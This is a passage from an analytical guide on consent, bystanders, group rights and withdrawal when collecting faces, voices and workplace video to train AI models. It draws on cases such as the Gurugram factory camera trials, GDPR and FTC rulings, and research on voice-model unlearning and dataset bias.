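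| Disputes | I will bring any dispute to confidential arbitration in the collector's home country. | I can complain to the data protection authority or sue in the courts where I live. |

The intermediary will lose some buyers because of the sound clause, mainly those unwilling to say what they want the recordings for. The clause also commits the intermediary to answering text messages for years. Each contributor should get her own copy of the agreement in a language she reads well, with the number for withdrawing at the top.

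## Getting consent from employees, bystanders and groups

Even a well-written agreement covers only the contributor who signs it, and only if she was free to refuse. Her signature isn't enough if her boss wants the recording, if it includes her friend's voice or her child's face, or if a model trained on it could put other people in her trade out of work. Two garment factories near Delhi had all of these problems in early 2026.

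### Cameras in two garment factories

Each morning for about two weeks in late March and early April, teams of young people came to the two factories and gave tailors, packers and thread-cutters cameras on headbands to wear during the shift. One factory, in Gurugram, belongs to Pearl Global Industries, which employs more than 30,000 people in five countries and supplies Zara, Gap and Primark. The other belongs to Pearl Apparel, an unconnected company with 500 to 600 workers. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* identified the Gurugram factory after a video of the cameras went viral. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), first published by openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers from the two factories.

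Workers heard several explanations for the filming, none of which mentioned robots. Human resources staff said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. The camera teams talked about calculating output and time. An HR manager at Pearl Apparel, whose own bosses hadn't told them the purpose, said the footage would train future workers. At Pearl Global, visiting executives said they wanted to know what people did during their shifts. Veena Devi took her camera off because it hurt her head, but her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on.

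The workers got a carton of warm mango drink in return. Objectways pays 250 rupees an hour for filming chores at home. At that rate, six hours a day for six days would have come to 9,000 rupees, or 30% to 60% of the monthly pay that workers at Pearl Global reported.

The cameras came from Egolab, a startup that two teenagers founded in January 2026. It offered factories a free efficiency report in return for the footage. Scroll obtained a sample report, which scores a "best worker" and a "worst worker" and lists staff idle time as 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees. It also describes workers from different stations gathering near the wearer of one camera between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. The teams at Pearl Global wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's factory ID, so somebody could have matched the footage to individual workers.

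Egolab's documents describe the workers as volunteers who opt in and can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing. Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, said the company had obtained consent "in our own way" but didn't explain how, and then stopped answering calls. Egolab and Pearl Global didn't reply to Scroll's written questions. Egolab, its new parent company Build AI and the two factory owners didn't respond to openDemocracy.

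The interviews aren't a survey, and the two articles disagree about working hours and wages. But managers at Pearl Apparel confirmed that they didn't know what the cameras were for. They couldn't have informed anyone else, so even a tailor willing to train a robot had no chance to agree to it.

Ankush Yadav and his friends at Pearl Apparel opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and everything they had said. Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. That may be true, since the cards held raw footage that could be edited later, but the workers had no way to check. Other workers switched the cameras off or repeatedly took them off and put them back on, which can also make the data less useful. One manager said that no worker wore the camera for all eight hours. Workers at Pearl Global also stopped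 work twice over pay during this period. The trials then ended quietly, and it's unclear whether the workers' resistance was the reason.

Build AI, an American company run by a 19-year-old and a 21-year-old, had bought Egolab in March for what one of the sellers called "seven figures". Build AI released 100,000 hours of first-person video to the public in December 2025, before the Pearl trials, so the release can't include footage from the trials. Neither article establishes where that footage went. Egolab names Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI in its documents among the companies its datasets are for, but this is only its own claim.

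### When a worker can't safely refuse

A housewife who films chores for an app loses only the next hour's fee if she stops, but a factory worker who takes off the camera may annoy the supervisor who decides her overtime. Fewer than 20% of Indian factory employees have a written contract to rely on. The preamble to the EU's GDPR warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power such as this.

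India's data protection act lets employers use personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect themselves from loss, as Pasi (2026) points out in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap*. Pasi thinks this exception could plausibly cover Egolab's productivity reports, but not the sale of the footage to AI companies. That distinction seems right, and a collector should apply it even before the act's main duties take effect in 2027. Otherwise, an employer could record workers under an exception meant for managing staff and then sell the footage as a dataset.

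Freelancers can also find it hard to refuse if they depend on one platform for their income. Scale AI, an American company, runs the platform Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rate answers for AI developers. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing people through biometric checks before they can earn money.

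Noyb's five complaints against Scale AI allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Workers also have to send an identity document and a video of their face to Persona, the company that counted fraudulent selfie checks, and allegedly have to repeat the check without being told why. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) mentions advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.

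Much of the evidence comes from *Surveillance at scale*, a report published on 15 October by DiPLab, a research group based in Paris, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis to support union action. The two groups interviewed 35 workers and identified 16 tracking programs. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that the programs sent data to social networks and to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The interviewees said they often had to hand over biometric data, according to *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026). DiPLab also found that the tracking data could be turned into a video that replays a whole work session.

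The report's technical findings are its strongest part, because other researchers can check which programs run on the platform and where they send data. Interviews with 35 people show that some had to submit face videos, but they can't show how common this is among 900,000 people. DiPLab and Reversing.Works also helped noyb with its complaints, so the report doesn't independently confirm those complaints.

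Scale AI is alleged to have broken the law, but no regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company rejected the complaints on 28 October, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them.

Scale AI's defence depends on workers being free to refuse. Carrer reports that the interviewees earned an average of about €1,200 a month, 30% below the cost of living, and weren't paid for time spent waiting for tasks. If workers lose their accounts for refusing to send a face video, those who need the money for rent will probably send one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which gives the platform a real reason to check identities. That could justify a check at sign-up and perhaps another after a suspicious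 login, but not an advertising tracker.

Legislators can also ban some kinds of monitoring even if workers consent. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, bans platforms from using automated systems to analyse workers' emotions or private conversations. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) notes that other legislatures often look to the EU for ideas about workers' digital rights, so similar rules may spread beyond Europe.

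A collector who wants to film employees should keep the employer out of their decision as far as possible. The collector's own staff should explain the project, pay the workers directly and give the employer neither footage nor productivity scores. Keeping refusals secret is harder, because everybody on a shop floor can see who isn't wearing a camera. One solution is to give every worker a paid hour in a separate room, where those who agree record and the others rest. This costs more, and the footage looks less like a real sewing line, but a worker can refuse without her supervisor finding out.

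### Other people in the recording

Phone calls are the simplest case, because there is usually only one other person and the caller can ask her for consent. American federal law lets one party record a call without the other's consent, but some states require everyone's agreement. Even where the law doesn't require her consent, the other person has as much claim to her voice as the caller has to his.

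An app can avoid recording the other person on a call by keeping only its own user's side. This protects the other person from voice cloning, but the user can still reveal private information about them by saying something like "So the scan found something on your liver?" The microphone can also pick up the other person's voice if they are on speakerphone, or if the "call" is really two people talking in the same room, as some of Neon's transcripts seemed to be.

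It would be better for the app to ask the other person at the start of the call, in her own language, and record nothing until she agrees. Both people should be paid. The user should also get a small fee if she refuses, because otherwise he has a reason to hide the recording or put pressure on her.

Filming in homes involves more people who need to be asked for consent, and fewer obvious moments to ask them. Pronto, an Indian home services app, ran a pilot in which its workers wore cameras in customers' homes to collect AI training data. The company says customers could choose whether to allow it. Pasi notes that Pronto's privacy rules deal with the customer, while the domestic worker wearing the camera has little part in the consent process. A customer's consent doesn't cover her husband, a visiting neighbour or the worker, who might well fear losing shifts if she refused. India's IT ministry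 is looking into the pilot.

Consent is even harder to get in public places. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) describes how the staffing company Instawork recorded vendors in a Bengaluru market to train humanoid robots. A collector can't get a signature from every shopper who walks past a stall. It can put up signs, record at quiet times and delete footage of anyone who objects, but a sign only gives notice and doesn't get consent, since people who need to shop there may have to walk past it anyway.

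Collectors usually rely on blurring faces. Blurring prevents most strangers from recognising a passer-by, and it makes the footage much less useful for passing an identity check. But it leaves voices, clothes, tattoos and the room unchanged. It does almost nothing to protect people close to the contributor, because anyone who recognises her kitchen can guess who the blurred man at the table is. The sample factory report has the same problem, since a manager who knows where people work can tell who was gathering near a camera without seeing their faces.

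Software also misses some faces. If a child appears for 10 minutes in a video with 30 frames a second, a detector that finds the face in 99% of the 18,000 frames would still leave it visible in 180, and one of those is enough to recognise the child.

People may also see the footage before anyone blurs it. Digital Watch's *Human workers behind AI training raise new privacy concerns* describes contract workers in Nairobi who review large volumes of images and video from AI devices. Their confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing what they see, but a person filmed at home might not want a stranger to see it at all. Cutting the whole scene on the contributor's phone before uploading the footage would protect bystanders better than blurring them later on a server.

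Children need stricter rules because they can't consent themselves, and a parent who earns money by filming has a financial reason to agree. Under India's act, a child is anyone under 18, and companies will need verifiable consent from a parent. A collector that only wants videos of cooking doesn't need the children, so it should ask parents to film when the children are out and cut any scene they enter. It should still pay for the full session, or parents will have a reason to leave the children in.

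A project that needs children's voices, such as speech recognition for schools, should also ask the child and accept a refusal. It should let the child withdraw the recordings on reaching adulthood, which is impossible once the project has released them openly.

To avoid most of these problems, the intermediary in the talking-avatar collection should record each adult alone in a closed room. If it wants natural conversation, it should treat both speakers as contributors, with a separate agreement and payment for each.

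### The case for asking the group

A recording could harm people who aren't in it, even if no bystanders are present and the worker is free to refuse. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, told Scroll that it doesn't matter whose hand is sewing the cloth, because nobody can trace the harm from one person's footage to one victim. A robot trained on footage of a thousand tailors could replace a tailor who never wore a camera. Kapoor concludes that workers need collective rights over such data, which she thinks falls outside India's data protection law. Her view of the law seems too broad, since Pasi notes that Egolab reportedly linked the original recordings to workers' IDs, but it may well be true of a dataset without those links.

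Individual consent can miss harm to a group, as an invented example shows. Suppose footage of 1,000 tailors helps to build a machine that costs 100,000 tailors $10 each, or $1 million. Divided equally, each recorded tailor's footage accounts for $1,000 of the loss, but she bears only one cent of that. She would therefore gain by accepting $22 for her footage, even though tailors as a whole would lose. Refusing alone wouldn't help much, because the collector could film someone else.

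The harm in this example is uncertain. Kapoor herself doubts that robots will soon take over India's textile factories, and some of the Pearl workers think a coat is too difficult for a robot to sew. Cheaper clothes would also benefit many people. But workers have the most bargaining power before they hand over the footage, so waiting for proof that they have lost jobs would be a mistake.

A *union* can negotiate what the cameras record, what the employer sees and how much everybody is paid. The work stoppages at Pearl Global led the company to agree to the new minimum wage, which suggests workers there could have bargained over cameras too. Most people who record at home have no union and might do better with a *data trust*, a form of shared ownership in which trustees must act in the members' interest.

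*Community approval* is the oldest of these arrangements in research. Many First Nations in Canada follow the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), which give the community authority over data about its members. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media keeps control of the speech recordings it has collected and licenses them for uses that benefit Māori. The Havasupai case shows why donors' consent alone may not be enough.

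### When the group overrules its members

A group can also treat its own members unfairly. A union of permanent staff might approve cameras that only temporary workers have to wear, or a council of elders might sell recordings of a language that younger speakers want to keep private. To prevent this, the collector can require consent from both the group and each individual, so that the group's approval only allows it to ask the members.

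A group's refusal is harder to handle. If a tailors' association could veto all footage of sewing, it could stop a widow from earning money by filming her own hands at home. She might never have joined the association, and the fee might matter more to her than competition from a robot ten years from now. The veto might not protect the trade either, because a developer could buy similar footage in Vietnam or Guatemala.

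Societies limit individual deals that harm others. A minimum wage, for example, stops people from offering to work for less, partly because their offers would lower other people's pay. This is a good reason to let a representative group set minimum terms, such as a fee for each buyer and a ban on productivity scores, but a weaker reason to let it forbid recording altogether. A veto makes most sense when the recording contains something that belongs to the group, such as a ceremony or a sacred story.

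Choosing a group is also a problem because the 2,000 contributors in Kenya, India and the United States have no shared employer, language or leader. An intermediary that appointed a "community panel" would probably pick agreeable people. It could instead let contributors elect a few representatives to negotiate terms for later buyers, with each contributor keeping the right to refuse. If 300 of the 2,000 came from one small language community, the intermediary should also ask that community's institutions before recording anyone.

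### Questions for a reviewer

To check whether workers can refuse without loss, a reviewer should ask what happened to those who said no, and talk to some of them without a manager present. If nobody refused, that is a warning sign that needs a good explanation. If each worker independently had only a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 workers at a site would agree is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This calculation is rough because workers influence each other.

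To check for bystanders, the reviewer should watch a random sample of the original clips with the sound on, because the blurred versions hide them. If bystanders appear in 1% of clips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one clip with a bystander. At 30 seconds each, 300 clips take two and a half hours to watch. If the reviewer finds a bystander, the collector doesn't have to throw out the whole dataset, but the reviewer should ask who the person is, whether they agreed and why the collector's checks missed them.

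*Who bears the effects?* This depends on what the model will do, so the reviewer should start with the developer's product plan and ask whose work or reputation the model could damage. A customer-service avatar might take work from call-centre staff in Nairobi and Chennai, most of whom will never have heard of the recordings. The reviewer should find out whether anyone representing these workers has seen the plan, and whether the developer changed anything after hearing their objections.

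## Handling withdrawal after a model has been trained

A contributor in Nairobi may decide to withdraw months after her session, when she learns that the avatar she helped to train could take work from call-centre staff in her city. By then, both the intermediary and other companies may hold copies of her 20-minute recording. It may also have been turned into a face or voice template, and have left traces in a model's parameters and in videos published by the model's users. The intermediary's file is easy to delete, but the rest is progressively harder to remove, and some of it cannot be removed at all.

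### How biobanks handle withdrawal

UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", the biobank stops contacting the person but keeps using their data and adding to it from their health records. Under "no further access", it also stops adding data, though researchers can still use what the person gave before. Under "no further use", it destroys the person's samples and information. UK Biobank says very few people have withdrawn.

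None of these levels undoes finished studies. Our Future Health, another British health programme, warns on its page *How can I leave the programme?* that even full withdrawal can't remove someone's data from research that has already happened. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) point out in *The evolution of withdrawal* that the right to leave "at any time" comes from experiments on people. A patient who leaves a drug trial stops taking the drug, but a biobank donor's data may already be part of dozens of analyses.

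Researchers also have to act on a withdrawal in their own projects, and until recently UK Biobank's platform left this to them. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, DNAnexus, the company behind the platform, introduced a voluntary tool in October 2025 and began enforcing withdrawals in April 2026. After at least two weeks' notice, researchers lose access to shared files that include the participant's data until they complete an update. This works because the biobank controls the platform that holds the files. An intermediary that lets developers download videos can't cut off access in the same way.

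An intermediary could copy the biobanks' three levels of withdrawal. A contributor could stop the messages (which would also stop new sales, since no reply counts as a refusal), refuse all new developers while the current one continues, or have everything deleted. But the biobanks' excuse about finished research is weaker for AI, because a model keeps producing new material and earning money, while a published study doesn't change.

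### Files, copies, templates and published videos

When a contributor withdraws, the intermediary should delete the transcript, the labels, the backups and any template along with the raw file.

To act on a withdrawal, a company has to find the person's data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, allows a company to discard identifying details if people knew about this and agreed. Someone who wants to withdraw can then send a picture or recording to help the company find her data. For a paid collection, it's better to keep the list of names and codes and store it separately from the videos, because searching 667 hours of video for one face would require the recognition software that the agreement rules out.

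European law also requires a company to tell everyone who received the data about a deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends recording who downloads a dataset and using the licence to require buyers to carry out deletions too. Copies that pass through several firms are harder to track.

Published videos from a general avatar model normally don't show the contributor, so there are none to take down when she withdraws. But every advertisement made with a licensed copy of someone's voice, such as Victoria Lynn Carroll's, contains that person's likeness. The contract for a licensed copy has to specify whether old advertisements stay online after the person withdraws.

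### Whether the model remembers her

Training spreads each recording's influence over a huge number of parameters, and nobody can identify which ones a particular person's recordings affected. Most of what the model learns from a recording is general, such as how lips move when people say "b". The exception is memorisation, in which the model retains an example closely enough to reproduce it.

Researchers first measured copying in image models by generating many pictures and searching the training set for near-copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews this work, including the best-known attack, in which Carlini and colleagues recovered 1,280 training images from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They could search the training set and trained several models on different parts of it, which an outsider usually couldn't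 do. Text captions and duplicates in the training data both made copying more likely.

A model can produce a near-copy of something it hasn't memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper about language models, gives an example in which ChatGPT exactly reproduced both a Star Trek quotation, probably from its training data, and original prose that wasn't in that data. The paper proposes running the same test on similar material that the model never trained on, and counting only results that clearly exceed that baseline. Suppose an avatar model produces faces that closely resemble 6 of the 2,000 contributors. If it also produces faces that closely resemble 5 of 2,000 similar people who were never recorded, the six matches are weak evidence of memorisation.

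Outsiders can now test whether a voice model was trained on a particular person's recordings, without seeing inside the model. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three existing text-to-speech models, training them further on a smaller dataset. Their test takes three clips of a person, has the model repeat the same words in her voice, and measures how closely the copies match the originals. The match tends to be closer if the model was trained on her recordings.

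Such tests are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random person from the training data above a random outsider, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1. On one model, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders, the test identified 85% of the people in the training data. Detecting whether a particular recording had been used in training was harder. At the same false alarm rate, the test identified only 28% of the recordings used, and the tester had to know which public model the developer had started from.

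These results show that it is possible to detect whether a model was trained on someone's voice, but not that anyone could recover her recording from the model. The models were also trained on fewer than 50 speakers, so one contributor among 2,000 would probably be harder to detect. Still, a developer can no longer assume that nobody will find out whose voices it used.

### Four ways to take someone out of a model

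In *full retraining*, the developer deletes the person's files and trains the model again from scratch. This guarantees that her recording has no influence on the new parameters, provided that no copy remains in the dataset and the developer doesn't start from an older model trained on it. It is also the most expensive method. An auditor can compare the list of training files with the list of withdrawals, then run a test like the one by Cai and colleagues. If that test worked as well on the avatar's voice model, it would flag about 34 of 40 withdrawn people before retraining and probably none afterwards.

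Even retraining a voice-cloning model without a contributor's recordings gives that person very little protection from being cloned, because such models can copy people they never trained on. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained a model without 10 of its speakers, each with about 20 minutes of audio, then gave it samples of the missing voices to copy. On a scale where higher means more alike, the similarity between copy and original fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The 10 speakers were a tiny part of a 50,000-hour dataset, so removing someone from a small dataset might have more effect.

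*Training in separable shards* splits the contributors into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' answers. When somebody withdraws, the developer retrains only her group's model, without her data. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining that her data no longer affects the system. To check it, an auditor also needs the record of who was in which group.

Training a separate model on each group of people saves less work when many people leave at once. With 20 groups of 100 people, one withdrawal means redoing a twentieth of the training. If 40 people leave together, each group has only about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of losing nobody, so the developer has to retrain about 17 of the 20 models. With 200 groups of 10, it would retrain about 36 of the 200 models, but each would have only 3.3 hours of video to learn from. Combining the models is also easier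 when their outputs are labels, which can be put to a vote, than when they have to produce one convincing video.

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the finished model instead of starting again. Kim and colleagues used the fact that their model speaks in a random voice if it gets text but no voice sample. They trained a copy of the model to respond in that way whenever it received one of the 10 voices, and to keep copying everybody else. The error that training reduces is a weighted sum:

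*L* = 0.2·*L*(other speakers) + 0.8·*L*(withdrawn speakers).

The method reduced similarity to the withdrawn voices from 0.708 to 0.169, about the level for two different people. Similarity to other speakers fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. The method also worked on a voice that had never been in the training data. Cruder methods did badly. One made the model produce noise for the withdrawn speakers, with 47% of words wrong, and also damaged its copies of other speakers' voices.

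Unlearning deals with cloning much better than retraining does, but it guarantees only the behaviour that somebody has tested. A model that answers in a random voice could pass the test by Cai and colleagues even though traces of the training remain in its parameters. Later training can also bring back behaviour that unlearning suppressed, so a verifier should train a copy of the model a little further and test again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning could affect people who merely sound like someone who withdrew.

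The method also has to train on the withdrawn person's voice, so the developer must apply the method before deleting her recording. A contract that forbids any further training on that recording would rule this out unless she agreed to this last use.

*Filtering outputs* blocks certain results without changing the model's parameters. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a way to suppress a chosen voice without retraining, by adjusting the model's internal signals as it generates speech. Filters require comparatively few resources, and testers can check them by trying to get around them. However, they offer no protection if someone obtains the model and runs it without the filter.

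A filter that recognises particular people needs a template of each one, so a company would have to keep biometric data on the people who withdrew. CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist, partly because a blacklist can help an attacker work out who objected. An avatar service could adopt a general rule against animating any portrait unless the person in it has agreed, which would protect everyone, including people who withdrew.

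### What the law can reach

Under the GDPR, if a developer trained a model with valid consent, a later withdrawal doesn't make that training unlawful. Whether the developer must then change the model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has addressed when an AI model counts as anonymous. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), a model fine-tuned on someone's voice to mimic it can't count as anonymous. For models with other aims, regulators decide case by case. The developer has to show that the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training set from the model, whether by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. One memorised face among 2,000 could therefore be enough to stop a model from counting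 as anonymous. The EDPB adds that withstanding known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, and that a public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use.

Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, the GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, so withdrawing consent doesn't affect the model's use. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to delete part or all of the dataset, or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. The opinion doesn't cover people who gave valid consent and later withdrew it.

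Under CNIL's guidance, a company normally has to respond to a request within a month, or three months if the work is complex. It can handle several requests together in the next retraining and use filters until then. It can also refuse to retrain if the cost is out of proportion to the risk. CNIL thinks a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from an expensive language model that describes public figures properly. But if an insurance model reveals what one customer received for a claim, the developer must look for a solution. A contributor whose face appears in an avatar model's output is in a position much closer to the insurance customer's.

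In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies that deceived people to delete models. Everalbum, a California photo storage company, switched on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement that required the company to delete those photos, the face templates of users who hadn't expressly consented, and any face recognition models developed with users' pictures. The final order covered models built even "in part" with users' biometric information, which included voice and gait, according to the law firm Weil.

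A settlement over data sharing may not require the deletion of models trained on that data. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the FTC's settlement in March 2026 prohibited OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle data. But the settlement didn't require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*.

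The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them and had never shared the data, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The deletion is a good result, but it came 12 years late and seems to be supported only by the company's own statements.

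A contributor who changes her mind can't count on an order like the one against Everalbum, because Everalbum had deceived its users. Kenya's High Court was also responding to wrongdoing when it ordered the deletion of iris data that World had collected unlawfully. If the company has done nothing wrong, what happens to the model after a withdrawal depends mostly on its agreement with the contributor.

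### When 40 of 2,000 people withdraw

If 2% of the contributors to the avatar collection withdraw, that is 40 people and about 13 of the 667 hours of video.

*Before any sale*, the intermediary deletes the 13 hours of recordings from the 40 people who withdrew, which leaves 1,960 people and about 653 hours. Replacing those 40 people at $22 each would cost $880 in payments, plus staff time. If the developer needs exactly 2,000 people, the intermediary can record 2,041 at the start to allow for withdrawals.

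After a sale to three developers, four companies hold the files. If all 40 people agreed to all three sales, the four companies have to delete about 53 hours of copies in total. If each developer has a 95% chance of finding every copy, the chance that all three succeed is 0.95^3, or 86%, which leaves a one in seven chance that at least one copy survives.

The intermediary shouldn't promise developers a refund for each deleted recording, because it would then have a reason to talk people out of withdrawing. It can instead quote a slightly lower price from the start and tell developers that the dataset may shrink.

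After training, the three developers could be in different positions. The first retrains its model every six months, so it can leave out the 13 hours next time at almost no extra cost. The second has no plans to retrain, and doing so would cost it, say, $1 million, or $25,000 for each person who withdrew. It has a good case for refusing to retrain unless the model reproduces somebody's face or voice. The third has published its model for anyone to download. It can release a new version and ask people to switch, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

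A delay before training would avoid some of these problems. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), an earlier draft of the French guidance, recommended a reasonable interval between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people could use their rights in time. The 2026 version unfortunately leaves this advice out, even though waiting is easy. If half of the 40 people change their minds in the first month, a developer that waits a month before training has only the other 20 to deal with afterwards.

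### What the consent form can promise

A form that says "you can withdraw your data at any time" is misleading if a model may already have been trained on the data. The word "irrevocable" is also misleading, because it implies that people can't withdraw at all. CNIL says companies should tell people in advance about limits on their rights, and should say so if they can't rule out that a model has memorised some of the data. The intermediary could use the following wording in its form if every developer has agreed to the same terms.

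| When you withdraw | What we promise | What we can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before we send out your recording | We will delete the recording, transcript, labels and backups within 30 days. | There are no exceptions at this stage. |
| After a developer has received it | We will tell the developer within a week to delete its copies, and we will send you its written answer. | We can't be certain that it has found every copy. |
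| After a developer has trained a model | The developer will leave your recording out of all later training. | The finished model will stay in use, and it may keep traces of your recording that nobody can find. |
| If the model produces your face or voice | The developer will block this, and will retrain or withdraw the model if the block fails. | We can't recall videos or models that other people have already downloaded. |
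| If you are worried about being copied | We will never sell a copy of your face or voice. | Someone with your photo or a few seconds of your speech may be able to copy you using other software. |

Some developers will refuse to promise that they will retrain or withdraw a model. The intermediary then has to find another developer or remove that promise from the form before anybody signs it.

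## Checking how the conditions of collection affect the model

A developer that refuses to promise contributors anything after training may still treat them better if bad treatment makes its model worse. To test properly whether it does, researchers would randomly assign similar people to two sets of conditions, train the same model separately on each group's recordings and compare the errors. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for faces, voices or movements. Some studies measure how the conditions affect the recordings and others measure how the recordings affect a model, but hardly any connect the two.

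### Google's search for darker faces

In 2019 Google was collecting face scans for the unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone. Face recognition had worked much worse on darker faces, partly because the training sets contained too few of them, as Fortune (2019) explains. Google therefore had a good reason to recruit people with dark skin. Its contractors from the staffing firm Randstad reportedly offered people in Atlanta a $5 gift card for a scan.

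Some of these workers told the New York Daily News that Google managers had instructed them to look for homeless people, who were unlikely to understand the deal or talk to the media. Permission to use their faces was buried in legal disclaimers. But according to DiversityInc, a source told the newspaper that no Google manager was present when Randstad advised contractors to target Black homeless people, so it's unclear who was responsible for the instruction.

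After the city of Atlanta demanded an explanation, Google suspended the collection and investigated. It concluded that the conduct had broken its rules on voluntary studies and said it would do all such work at its own sites from then on, according to 11Alive's *Google making changes to controversial program that allegedly targeted Atlanta's black homeless*.

Google's statement doesn't mention whether the scans made face unlock more accurate. They may well have, since a scan contains the same information whether or not the person understood the form. The new rule gave Google more control over how staff treated volunteers, but it may also have made the volunteers less varied, because people who can visit a Google office differ from people on the street in Atlanta.

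### Sony's photographs with consent

Sony AI, Sony's research division, took a slower and more expensive approach with its image set FHIBE. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the set's 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Nearly 45% of the images are from Africa. Developers can use the set to test their models for bias but not to train ordinary products.

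Contributors sent up to ten photographs of themselves to data vendors and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Sony required the vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that. Sony also told the vendors not to offer referral bonuses or help people sign up, so that nobody would rush contributors past the consent form.

Before agreeing to take part, people learned that strangers might use their pictures for deepfakes. They can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep the money. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony then publishes a new version without the withdrawn pictures and emails every user asking them to delete the old one. Sony also tries to replace the pictures so that the dataset stays as large and varied.

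Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and another $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. Sony removed 6,868 images that were poor or didn't follow the instructions, and another 5,855, a fifth of those it bought, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. Xiang and colleagues admit that collecting enough data to train a modern model this way would be very expensive.

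### Finding the cause of an error gap

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They more often did worst on people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

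Some of these gaps might not close if developers recruited more people from the affected group. For example, three models that compare faces were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. Developers could train such models to cope with changes of hairstyle. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.

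Software that finds people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE and on people with lighter skin in FACET, an image set made without its subjects' consent. When the researchers looked only at FHIBE pictures in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. Thousands more scans of dark-skinned people wouldn't have solved that problem, so a developer should look for the cause of a gap before collecting more faces.

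FHIBE is small for this kind of work, with a median of nine images for each combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone. The researchers compared only groups of at least ten people. They also tested mostly older public models, so their results don't show how well a product launched in 2026 works.

### Accents in synthetic voices

Similar gaps exist in synthetic speech. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested ready-made English voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify. They played the voices to 250 people whose accents matched the companies' labels and asked which accent they heard.

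For ElevenLabs, listeners agreed with the American label every time and with the British label 82% of the time. They agreed with the Indian label 12% of the time, the African label 10% of the time and the Australian label never. Most listeners who disagreed heard an American or British voice. Speechify did better, with agreement ranging from 67% for Indian voices to 98% for American ones.

A standard quality test would have missed this problem, because a voice can sound natural and clear but have the wrong accent, and listeners' ratings of naturalness and clarity didn't differ significantly by accent. One speaker with an African accent said in an interview about existing voice products that "maybe they were not meant for us".

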